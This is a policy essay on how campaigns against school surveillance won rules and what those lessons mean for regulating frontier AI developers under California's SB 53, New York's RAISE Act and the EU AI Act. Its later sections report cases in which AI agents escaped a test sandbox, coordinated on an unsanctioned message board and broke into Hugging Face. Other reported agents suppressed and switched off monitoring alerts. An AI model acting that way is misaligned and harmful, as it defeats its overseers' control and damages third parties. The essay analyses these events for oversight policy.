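Political scientists call this tactic venue shopping. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, defines it as finding the decision setting that offers the best chance of reaching one's goals. The theory comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who studied how industries such as nuclear power and tobacco lost decades-old political protection. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), a book proposal, they argued that different venues can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at the same time.

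In Lockport, the school board, the education department and the legislature each faced a different question about the same cameras. The campaigners tried the board, the voters, the department, the legislature and a court without planning the sequence in advance, which matches Pralle's observation that venue shopping can be more experimental and less calculated than people assume.

E. E. Schattschneider, an earlier political scientist, focused more on the audience. He argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that every person who joins a conflict changes its balance, so the losing side has a reason to draw in more people, typically by appealing to a public authority. In his 1960 book, quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, he imagined a village of 1,000 people in a state of 3.5 million. Taking the village's quarrel to the state level multiplies its scope by 3,500. By the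 same arithmetic, taking Lockport's dispute to the legislature multiplied its scope by about 1,000.

In Lockport, the decision-maker and the audience changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. At the City University of New York, the audience was large, with close to 28,000 signatures, but the administration kept control of the decision and its rule left proctoring available. In Marseille, a handful of associations persuaded a court to annul a plan outright. The last two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that a new decision-maker matters more than a large number of signatures.

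The decision-maker's existing commitments probably explain why. In 2014, when no Missouri district had adopted radio-frequency tracking tags in student ID cards, the legislature overrode the governor's veto to restrict them. The sponsor hoped to act before districts paid for the tags, which he expected to cost each district at least half a million dollars, according to a Stateline report on FlaglerLive, a Florida news site. Fairfax's vote was easy for the same reason. Worthington, Ohio, by contrast, had already put Flock plate readers at its high schools after a state grant covered $30,000 of the $35,000 cost. In September 2026, the month of Fairfax's ban, Worthington Schools' *High School Entrance Security Cameras (Flock System)* (2026) was explaining the cameras to families.

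New York City is an exception to the pattern because its administration reversed itself. It issued guidance on AI in schools in March. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that by June, 29 of the 51 city council members had signed a letter criticizing the guidance for neglecting parents, teachers and data privacy. In September Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced the one-year moratorium, which affects nearly 600,000 students, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). In *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) credits parent organizing with forcing the change.

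Schattschneider explains this case better than Baumgartner and Jones, because the audience grew while the decision-maker stayed the same. Withdrawing a guidance document also cost the city much less than scrapping its cameras would have cost Lockport. But days before classes began, Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which tools the ban covered.

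Opponents can also look for a better venue. Colorado's school districts lost in the legislature in 2022, then used the state's task force to draft the exceptions that became law in 2025. Pralle's later study of Canadian campaigns against lawn pesticides, *The "Mouse That Roared"* (2006), warns that changing venue can backfire. Aaron Ogletree's case against Cleveland State shows a milder version of the risk, since the trial court's ruling in his favor could be appealed.

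### Records, allies and faulty products

Internal records gave the New York campaign its best arguments, but similar records in Texas did not lead to a rule. In 2019, the school district in Santa Fe, Texas, tested facial recognition from the Israeli company AnyVision for a week. According to The Markup's *This Manual for a Popular Facial Recognition Tool* (2021), which reviewed hundreds of emails and other public records, the district uploaded more than 5,000 student photographs for the test. The system made over 164,000 detections, 1,100 of them of a single student. A sales manager reported this figure to the district as a success.

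The user guide revealed more than the emails. AnyVision marketed the product as a watch-list system, but the software logged every face on camera, grouped the images that seemed to show the same person, and kept them for 30 days by default. Customers could upload a photograph and search the stored images. A "Privacy Mode" ignored everyone not on a watch list, but it was off by default. Lockport used a different company's software, so the guide does not establish whether Lockport's system collected student data. It shows that a district can sincerely describe a product as a watch list while the product records everyone.

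These disclosures were at least as embarrassing as Lockport's, yet a Santa Fe trustee who had supported the purchase told The Markup that he had heard no complaints about privacy or misidentification. Records seem to help a campaign that is already pressing an authority that can act on them. The Lockport documents reached a civil liberties group that was already pressing a New York state department with the power to demand a privacy assessment, while the Santa Fe documents reached readers of a news site.

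Allies helped pass rules, but several campaigns won with few. More than 100 organizations supported New York's bill, which passed despite objections from the state's school boards association. Colorado's 2022 moratorium had only three individual supporters at its Senate hearing, while the looser 2025 law had the support of a teachers' union, the ACLU and Common Cause. Their support may still have shaped the law's details, since the right to seek an injunction was added during that session. In Chicago, a majority of the outgoing board signed the pledge, but the board adopted no moratorium.

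Software errors gave campaigners good material but rarely decided the result. New York's Assembly voted before the public learned that Lockport's system misidentified Black students and adults more often. The Dutch experiment in which Proctorio missed all six cheaters appeared a year after most of the student petitions. The clearest exceptions are the law school and accountancy exams, whose organizers abandoned most remote testing when cheating threatened the value of their own exams. Wrongful flags, by contrast, mostly harm the people flagged, who do not sign the contract.

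A rule that depends on a product's faults is also easier to undo. The state's privacy officer told WAMC that New York might revisit its ban if the technology overcame its problem with false matches. A more accurate camera would not resolve the French court's objections about necessity and consent.

Florida is a useful test because campaigners there had few of these advantages. In 2013 Polk County schools began scanning pupils' eyes, without asking their parents, to track them on school buses. Dorothy Hukill, a Republican state senator, responded with a bill to ban the collection of students' biometric data. The Senate passed it by 38 votes to 1, amid complaints about the state's move to the Common Core school standards, according to News4Jax's *Florida Senate passes student data privacy bill* (2014). Governor Rick Scott signed it in May 2014, making Florida the first state with such a ban.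 Accounts of the law mention no leaked documents or union campaign. Security Magazine's *Florida Senate approves bill banning biometrics in schools* quotes Hukill as saying that the risk of losing the data to theft or accident outweighed any benefit. She did not argue that the scanners made mistakes.

Florida's legislature had bought no scanners, and parents of any party could share a simple grievance. The Florida case supports the explanation based on who decides and weakens the ones based on records, coalitions and bad products. Resentment over Common Core may also have contributed, though nobody can tell how many votes it added.

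### Shootings, the pandemic and the case for cameras

Shocks have helped sellers at least as often as they have helped campaigners. The Sandy Hook shooting led to Lockport's purchase of cameras, and the pandemic created the mass market for proctoring. But the pandemic's school closures also made it easy for New York's senators to vote against the cameras.

In May 2018 a student shot and killed ten people at Santa Fe High School. Parents called for better protection, and the board approved $2.1 million for security and building upgrades, including facial recognition, according to EdSurge's *Does Facial Recognition Belong in Schools?* (2024). The neighbouring Texas City district bought a system for $621,000. Its head of security, a former Secret Service agent, said his philosophy was to "fight fire with fire" (Privacy International's *Texas school builds $600,000 surveillance system*). Barbers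 Hill, another Texas district, has cameras at 32 entryways and paid $131,000 for AnyVision software. The district's database includes past and current students (Privacy International's *Barbers Hill school district uses facial recognition technology*).

Schattschneider argued only that a larger audience changes the balance, and in Texas the change favoured cameras. Parents can want more cameras in ordinary years too. In June 2026 mothers of children with special needs in Bakersfield, California, brought their school board 5,000 signatures asking for cameras in special education classrooms (Rivera (2026), in *Parents deliver 5,000 signatures calling for cameras in Special Education classrooms*). Lockport's petition against facial recognition had about one-fiftieth as many signatures, though the cameras requested in Bakersfield were for watching over classrooms and did not depend on software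 that identifies faces.

School officials who buy these systems have a serious argument. They are responsible for children's lives, they cannot know in advance which precaution will matter, and voters would not forgive them for rejecting one that might have worked. The Santa Fe trustee said, "We'll take every layer of security we can get."

No study has shown that facial recognition prevented a school shooting. Several executives of facial recognition companies that work with schools told CNET in 2020 that they did not expect their products to stop shootings, Lieberman reported. But shootings are so rare that a prevention effect would be very hard to detect. In a hypothetical group of 200 districts with cameras, where each would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack in any year, we should expect one attack over five years if the cameras do nothing, and half an attack if they prevent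 half of attacks. The chance of five years with no attack is about 37 percent in the first case and 61 percent in the second, so researchers who saw no attacks in that time could not tell whether the cameras had worked.

Because the evidence is missing, whichever side has to prove its case about the cameras will lose, at least for many years. The lack of evidence doesn't show that the cameras are useless. New York's commissioner put the burden of proof on the technology's supporters, while the boards in Texas put it on critics. Many people would put it on supporters, because the cameras' cost and their effect on every student's privacy are certain and the benefit is not, though a parent in Santa Fe could reasonably disagree.

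Smaller benefits would be much easier to measure. A district could count its alerts, say how many were correct, and report what staff did next. Public accounts offer mixed anecdotes instead. Simonite and Barber's *The Delicate Ethics of Using Facial Recognition in Schools* reports that cameras checked a crowd of 9,000 as people walked into Texas City's 2019 graduation. The district used the system to remove an expelled student from his sister's graduation. It also used the system to try to identify a child who had licked a surveillance camera, and to keep out a woman who had argued with the head of security, The Markup reported, citing WIRED. Removing an expelled student is what the district bought the system to do, though the reason for his expulsion matters. Keeping out the woman has little to do with shootings.

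### What happens when nobody acts

Baumgartner and Jones describe politics as long quiet periods broken by short bursts of rapid change. Campaigners usually win a rule during a burst, then must keep it through the quiet years, when reporters and volunteers have moved on. The rule's effect when nobody is paying attention therefore matters a great deal.

New York's moratorium stayed in place through 13 months of official delay, but Colorado's was about to expire, so its supporters had to bargain. At universities, expiry helped campaigners, because the proctoring ended when the licences ran out.

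Florida chose the strongest default. Its ban had no end date, and the only exemption for an existing system let districts keep palm scanners in their lunch lines for one more school year, according to the text published by the Florida Senate. By contrast, Colorado's 2022 exemption for old contracts also covered renewals, so it lasted as long as the moratorium did. Florida's ban was still in the 2017 statutes, according to the Florida House of Representatives, after three years in which a new legislature could have repealed it.

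### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition of the banned technology is harder to evade but creates more opponents. New York's moratorium covered the fingerprint readers that some schools used for lunch payments, so districts with no interest in watch lists had a reason to want the law changed. In 2023 the state education commissioner lifted the ban on those tools and, in her order, described the concerns about fingerprint identification as minimal. Products like Avigilon's Appearance Search also had a better chance of escaping the narrower ban that remained.

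Florida's law banned lunch scanners too and seems to have survived the industry's opposition. It listed "a facial geometry scan" as an example of biometric information four years before Lockport's residents first objected to their cameras. But the ban on collecting or retaining such information covers students, parents and siblings, according to the Florida Senate's official summary, so a district with a watch list of barred strangers could try Lockport's argument that it stores nothing about students. The word "collect" probably weakens that argument in Florida, since the software has to measure a student's face before it can discard the result.

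Emergency exceptions are a common way to loosen a ban. Before Massachusetts restricted police use of facial recognition in December 2020, its governor insisted on looser rules for emergencies, Lieberman reported. Colorado's districts also asked for emergency exceptions. Such exceptions are hard to oppose because everyone wants to find a missing child, but a school can use cameras in an emergency only if it has already installed them.

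### When the regulator also approves the purchases

New York's education department enforces the ban and, since 2024, has also approved districts' bond-funded camera plans itself. This gives it leverage because it can refuse the money before a district signs anything, whereas a separate inspector would usually arrive after the cameras were installed.

But the department has little incentive to recheck school plans it approved, because if it found face search running in one of those schools, it would be reporting its own mistake. The same goes for the Avigilon plans that the earlier review board approved, because the education commissioner sat on that board.

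Letting outsiders enforce the rule removes this conflict, if they can afford to sue. Illinois's biometric law awards legal fees to people who win, and Colorado's law does not. Verkada's decision to switch off features in Illinois, but not in New York schools, suggests that vendors notice such differences in enforcement. New York could keep the department's power over funding and let parents sue with their legal costs covered, though districts would object that the money would come out of their budgets.

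### The disputes that left no trace

These comparisons rely on cases that somebody wrote about. Privacy International notes that no systematic global record exists of facial recognition in schools. *We felt blindsided* (Anglin, 2026) reports that families in Fort Worth, Texas, learned only after the 2026 school year had started that the district had put web cameras in some classrooms. Schattschneider observed that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to give it no arena, and a purchase that nobody hears about has that effect. A Dallas Morning News investigation, summarized in IAPP's *Texas schools increase student monitoring*, found 200 Texas districts with contracts for software that monitors students' devices or social media. Probably few of those contracts caused a public fight.

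The record probably overstates how often campaigns succeed, because campaign groups publicize their victories. It may also understate how often school boards listen. When a few parents phone a board member and the board drops a proposal, there is no petition, lawsuit or news story. Lockport became famous partly because its board refused. Campaigners who win locally have no need to go further, so the advantage of going over a board's head may look larger than it is.

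Failed bills are a partial remedy because legislatures keep records of them. According to the Stateline report, 36 states considered 110 bills on student data in 2014. At least 39 of the bills addressed biometrics, and 14 of those passed. That is a little over a third, but the subject got unusual attention that year, so the success rate in a normal year is probably lower. Most of the laws were much weaker than Florida's. Kansas required consent, while New Hampshire, North Carolina and Colorado only stopped their state education departments from storing biometric data in student records. A Republican legislator in Texas had pushed a bill on tracking tags for several years without success, although a similar bill in Missouri passed over a veto.

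Moving a campaign to the legislature therefore doesn't guarantee a win. New York's campaigners have failed three times since 2024 to get the ban written into statute, despite a popular cause and a sympathetic Senate. In December 2020, a privacy consultant told Lieberman that other states would possibly, "even likely", take up restrictions on facial recognition in schools the following year. Colorado passed a moratorium in 2022, but its schools can now buy the cameras again.

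Some districts also stop using surveillance systems without any campaign victory. In response to a 2024 public records request, the Texas City school district said it had not used its facial recognition service since 2020, according to MuckRock's *Public Information Request* (2024). The district had spent $621,000 on the system and stopped using it within about two years. No known rule made it stop or would prevent it from buying another.

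## The rules that bind frontier AI developers, and how they are enforced

A school board can forbid its staff to use Gemini, but it cannot make Google test the model. California and the European Union already impose duties on developers, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a Washington think tank. The state laws mostly require companies to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report the most serious accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. California officials concluded that the state's frontier law did not require a report, and the attorney general sued in November under much older laws.

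### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

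A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months by default. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

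The law sets no safety standard. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers need only disclose "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The law's strongest clause requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes their own commitments binding. But each company decides what to commit to, so it can promise little, and it may weaken its framework later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

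An early dispute was about the wording of such a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that its safety report had clarified what the framework meant. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would have to decide how far a company may interpret its own framework in its favour.

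Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking that penalty. California had announced no penalty under the law by early December 2026.

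Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents have stronger rights than the public. They may take concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and may sue if the company retaliates. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

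Most of what the state learns will stay confidential. Incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a request like the one that exposed Lockport's planning would fail. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the governor's changes

The New York legislature passed a much stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

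Governors of New York can ask for amendments to a bill before they sign it. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, noted that the act could end up closer to SB 53 if Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes, and that closer alignment would help answer the criticism that states were creating a "patchwork" of AI laws. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments became law in March 2026.

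The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires similar frameworks and transparency reports. Its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is stricter, at 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must register with the office and help pay for it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No penalties apply until the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

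The amendments removed the only rule that would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release. Opponents of such rules argue that nobody can yet say in advance how much risk from a model is unreasonable. Other manufacturers have to make that judgment under negligence law, but they usually have decades of accidents to learn from. California had already made a similar choice when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

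### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2, 2025, these companies have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before that date.

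Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and applies whatever the developer's revenue. Providers must evaluate these models, including by having testers try to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. California's law requires a developer to describe its approach to mitigation, while the EU act requires it to reduce the risks.

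The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives any official. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, so a fine in the first few months was unlikely. The Commission had announced none by early December 2026.

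A voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that refuses still has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
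| Threshold for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ operations for systemic-risk duties |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
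| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalties announced | None | Not yet possible | None |

### What people affected can do

A person harmed by a model cannot sue the developer under any of these three laws. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty under SB 53, and the RAISE Act rules out a private right of action. The AI Act gives people no right to claim damages, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. A business that has built a product on a model can at least complain to the AI Office.

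SB 53 expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) counted more than a dozen private suits against the company over alleged harms. A Californian business that lost money might also argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice under the state's competition law, though no court has tested that argument.

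### The federal attempt to override state laws

Federal preemption could override the two state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause that July by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters of the clause argued that developers cannot build one model to fit fifty sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, objected that Congress would cancel state protections without replacing them.

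In December 2025, President Trump tried another route, an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws and asked his advisers for a bill that would override them. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on state governments' own use of AI, so limits on AI in classrooms are less at risk than SB 53.

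Congress has not acted on the request. Barmann (2026) noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. SB 53 remains enforceable until Congress passes a law or a court intervenes.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The state also cancelled any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a Californian city or county had adopted since the start of 2025.

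Federal preemption might hurt SB 53 more than the lawsuits against OpenAI. The House's 2025 preemption text exempted requirements in generally applicable laws, such as those against deceiving consumers. If a future act kept that exception, a state could still sue a developer for misleading the public even if its frontier AI statute were preempted.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face

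In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 1,200 agents had found one another on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

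The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which on July 16 described a breach involving more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

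His answer follows from how narrowly SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

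The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue either way about whether a test of hacking skill is designed to elicit an escape. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois. New York's law was not yet in force.

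An episode that OpenAI disclosed in October fits the deception category better. Boone reports that the company found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The agents were doing real work, not being tested. Whether they increased catastrophic risk enough to qualify is still open to dispute. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because these reports are confidential.

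Rules that apply only after an injury miss near misses, which aviation regulators collect reports of because they are often the best warning of a later disaster. LawAI argues for mandatory reporting on the related ground that companies know far more about the technology than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. But under a broader reporting duty, a developer that runs thousands of tests could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports.

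Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to Pho. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that those did not trigger the law either. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September, Wiener, the RAISE Act's sponsor Alex Bores and an Illinois legislator asked the leading companies for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They presumably sought a pledge because it could come sooner than an amendment to the binding rules they had written.

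### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state could still treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice.

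Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguards it puts on its public models, tested the models in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It describes other attacks, including one on a foreign government's health database and one on OpenAI's own systems.

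The deception claim is that these events contradict OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. That sounds like a breach of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but the state can seek only a civil penalty under that law. A nuisance claim can lead to an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which Bonta says is his main goal.

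The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, and asks for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The total depends on how the court counts violations. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each misleading communication as a violation, and Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million at $1,250 each.

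Whether nuisance law fits is uncertain. It began with things like blocked roads and foul air, and states have since tried to apply it to products. California won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it ruled that the state had stretched the law too far. Bonta should have an easier case because the danger came from OpenAI's own testing, not from a product it had sold. OpenAI can answer that it has fixed the sandbox and that nothing is left to abate.

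OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta lend his objection some support, but other companies' failures are not a legal defence.

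The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire, and the complaint says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Citing the complaint, Headwaters Wire also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1. The company announced that pause itself, and no frontier AI law in California would have let an official order one.

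### Florida and eight other states

Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls it the first such case by a state. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. It is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also claims negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026). The state wants an injunction, damages, surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, a risk he does not face from a frontier law's penalty on the company.

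Strict liability would make OpenAI responsible for a defective product even if the company had been careful, but only if ChatGPT counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death go ahead against another chatbot company, Character.AI. Florida's own case is in a state court, which does not have to follow that ruling.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These claims fall under consumer law. A frontier statute like SB 53 would barely apply to them because it sets its threshold for catastrophe at 50 casualties in one incident, and the alleged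 harms happened to people one at a time.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. No court had ruled on the merits of any of these state suits by early December 2026.

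## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI developers

A school that turns off its cameras has dealt with most of the problem, because the cameras watch only the people in that school. But a frontier model can do damage before anyone buys it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models in OpenAI's own test broke into Hugging Face. Because of this difference, some lessons from the school campaigns apply to frontier AI developers much better than others. Local fights over data centres offer a further check, because towns can refuse to allow the buildings even though they cannot regulate the models.

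### Refusing to buy

Universities ended much of their exam proctoring by letting licences lapse, and Frederick County's school board has banned students from using generative AI. Such decisions apply only within the institution. They don't stop a developer from training its next model, testing it or letting its own staff use it. Customers have no say over that internal use, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to report its risks to the state.

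Buyers could influence more of what a developer does if they set conditions for the whole company. A state government could refuse to buy from any developer that does not tell it about near misses, including those in internal tests. But the developer has to want the contract enough to accept the condition. When Google tied its search engine to its AI features, even Los Angeles had to set up its own filters. A state or the federal government might win a concession that a school district cannot. Refusing to buy helps against the risks that frontier laws address only if the buyer sets conditions for the whole company.

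### Getting the records

Opponents of Lockport's school surveillance got their best material from the school district's emails, which New York's freedom of information law required it to hand over. That law does not apply to private developers, and SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law. Outsiders first heard of the July break-in from Hugging Face, the victim. The claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times became public only when California's attorney general sued.

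There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper will write as little as the law allows, and a full account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the escape. The system American pilots use to report near misses is confidential because they would otherwise say less. But that system also publishes the reports with the names removed, so other pilots can learn from them. SB 53 will give the public only anonymized totals, which can show how many incidents occurred but not how they happened.

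Campaigners can still request records from the public bodies that deal with developers. Vice obtained the emails about Lockport's faulty gun detector through records requests, although SN Technologies was a private company. Records alone may change nothing. The Santa Fe school district's emails were at least as embarrassing as Lockport's, but no authority was pressing the district to explain them. To get information from developers themselves, legislators have to write disclosure into the law, and they would do more by giving an inspector access to internal test records than by having more documents published.

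### Rules that survive neglect

New York's moratorium on biometric technology in schools stayed in force through 13 months of official delay because only the education commissioner could end it. No frontier AI law now in force keeps a model off the market until an official acts. California's SB 53 has no end date, but it lets developers release models without anyone's approval, so a model stays on the market if officials do nothing. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the model stays available until then.

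A bill in Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, comes closer. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Such a law would not end the halt automatically. A clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* keeps the halt in place until a law "expressly terminates the moratorium", whereas one commissioner could lift the rule in New York.

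Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced a companion House bill in June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal has gained little support, partly because members of both parties fear falling behind China. Opponents also have a strong argument about disruption. Schools would lose little by going without face scans for three years, but a national halt would hold up a whole industry until Congress agreed on a law, and Congress has argued about AI laws since at least 2025 without passing a comprehensive one.

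A narrower rule could keep the advantage of New York's approach with fewer drawbacks. After a serious loss of control, a law could bar the developer from running the system involved until an official had reviewed the fix. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, it decided for itself when to resume, but under such a rule it would have needed an official's agreement. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to decide quickly. Otherwise developers, with far more money at stake, would complain about delay as the Security Industry Association did in New York.

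### Who checks the definitions

Avigilon maintained that Appearance Search was not full facial recognition, and New York approved plans that included its products. Frontier AI laws use computing power and revenue to define which companies they cover. These thresholds are harder to dispute than a phrase like "verifying a person's identity", and the largest developers are unlikely to deny that they meet them. But developers keep the records of how many computing operations they used, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model below the threshold.

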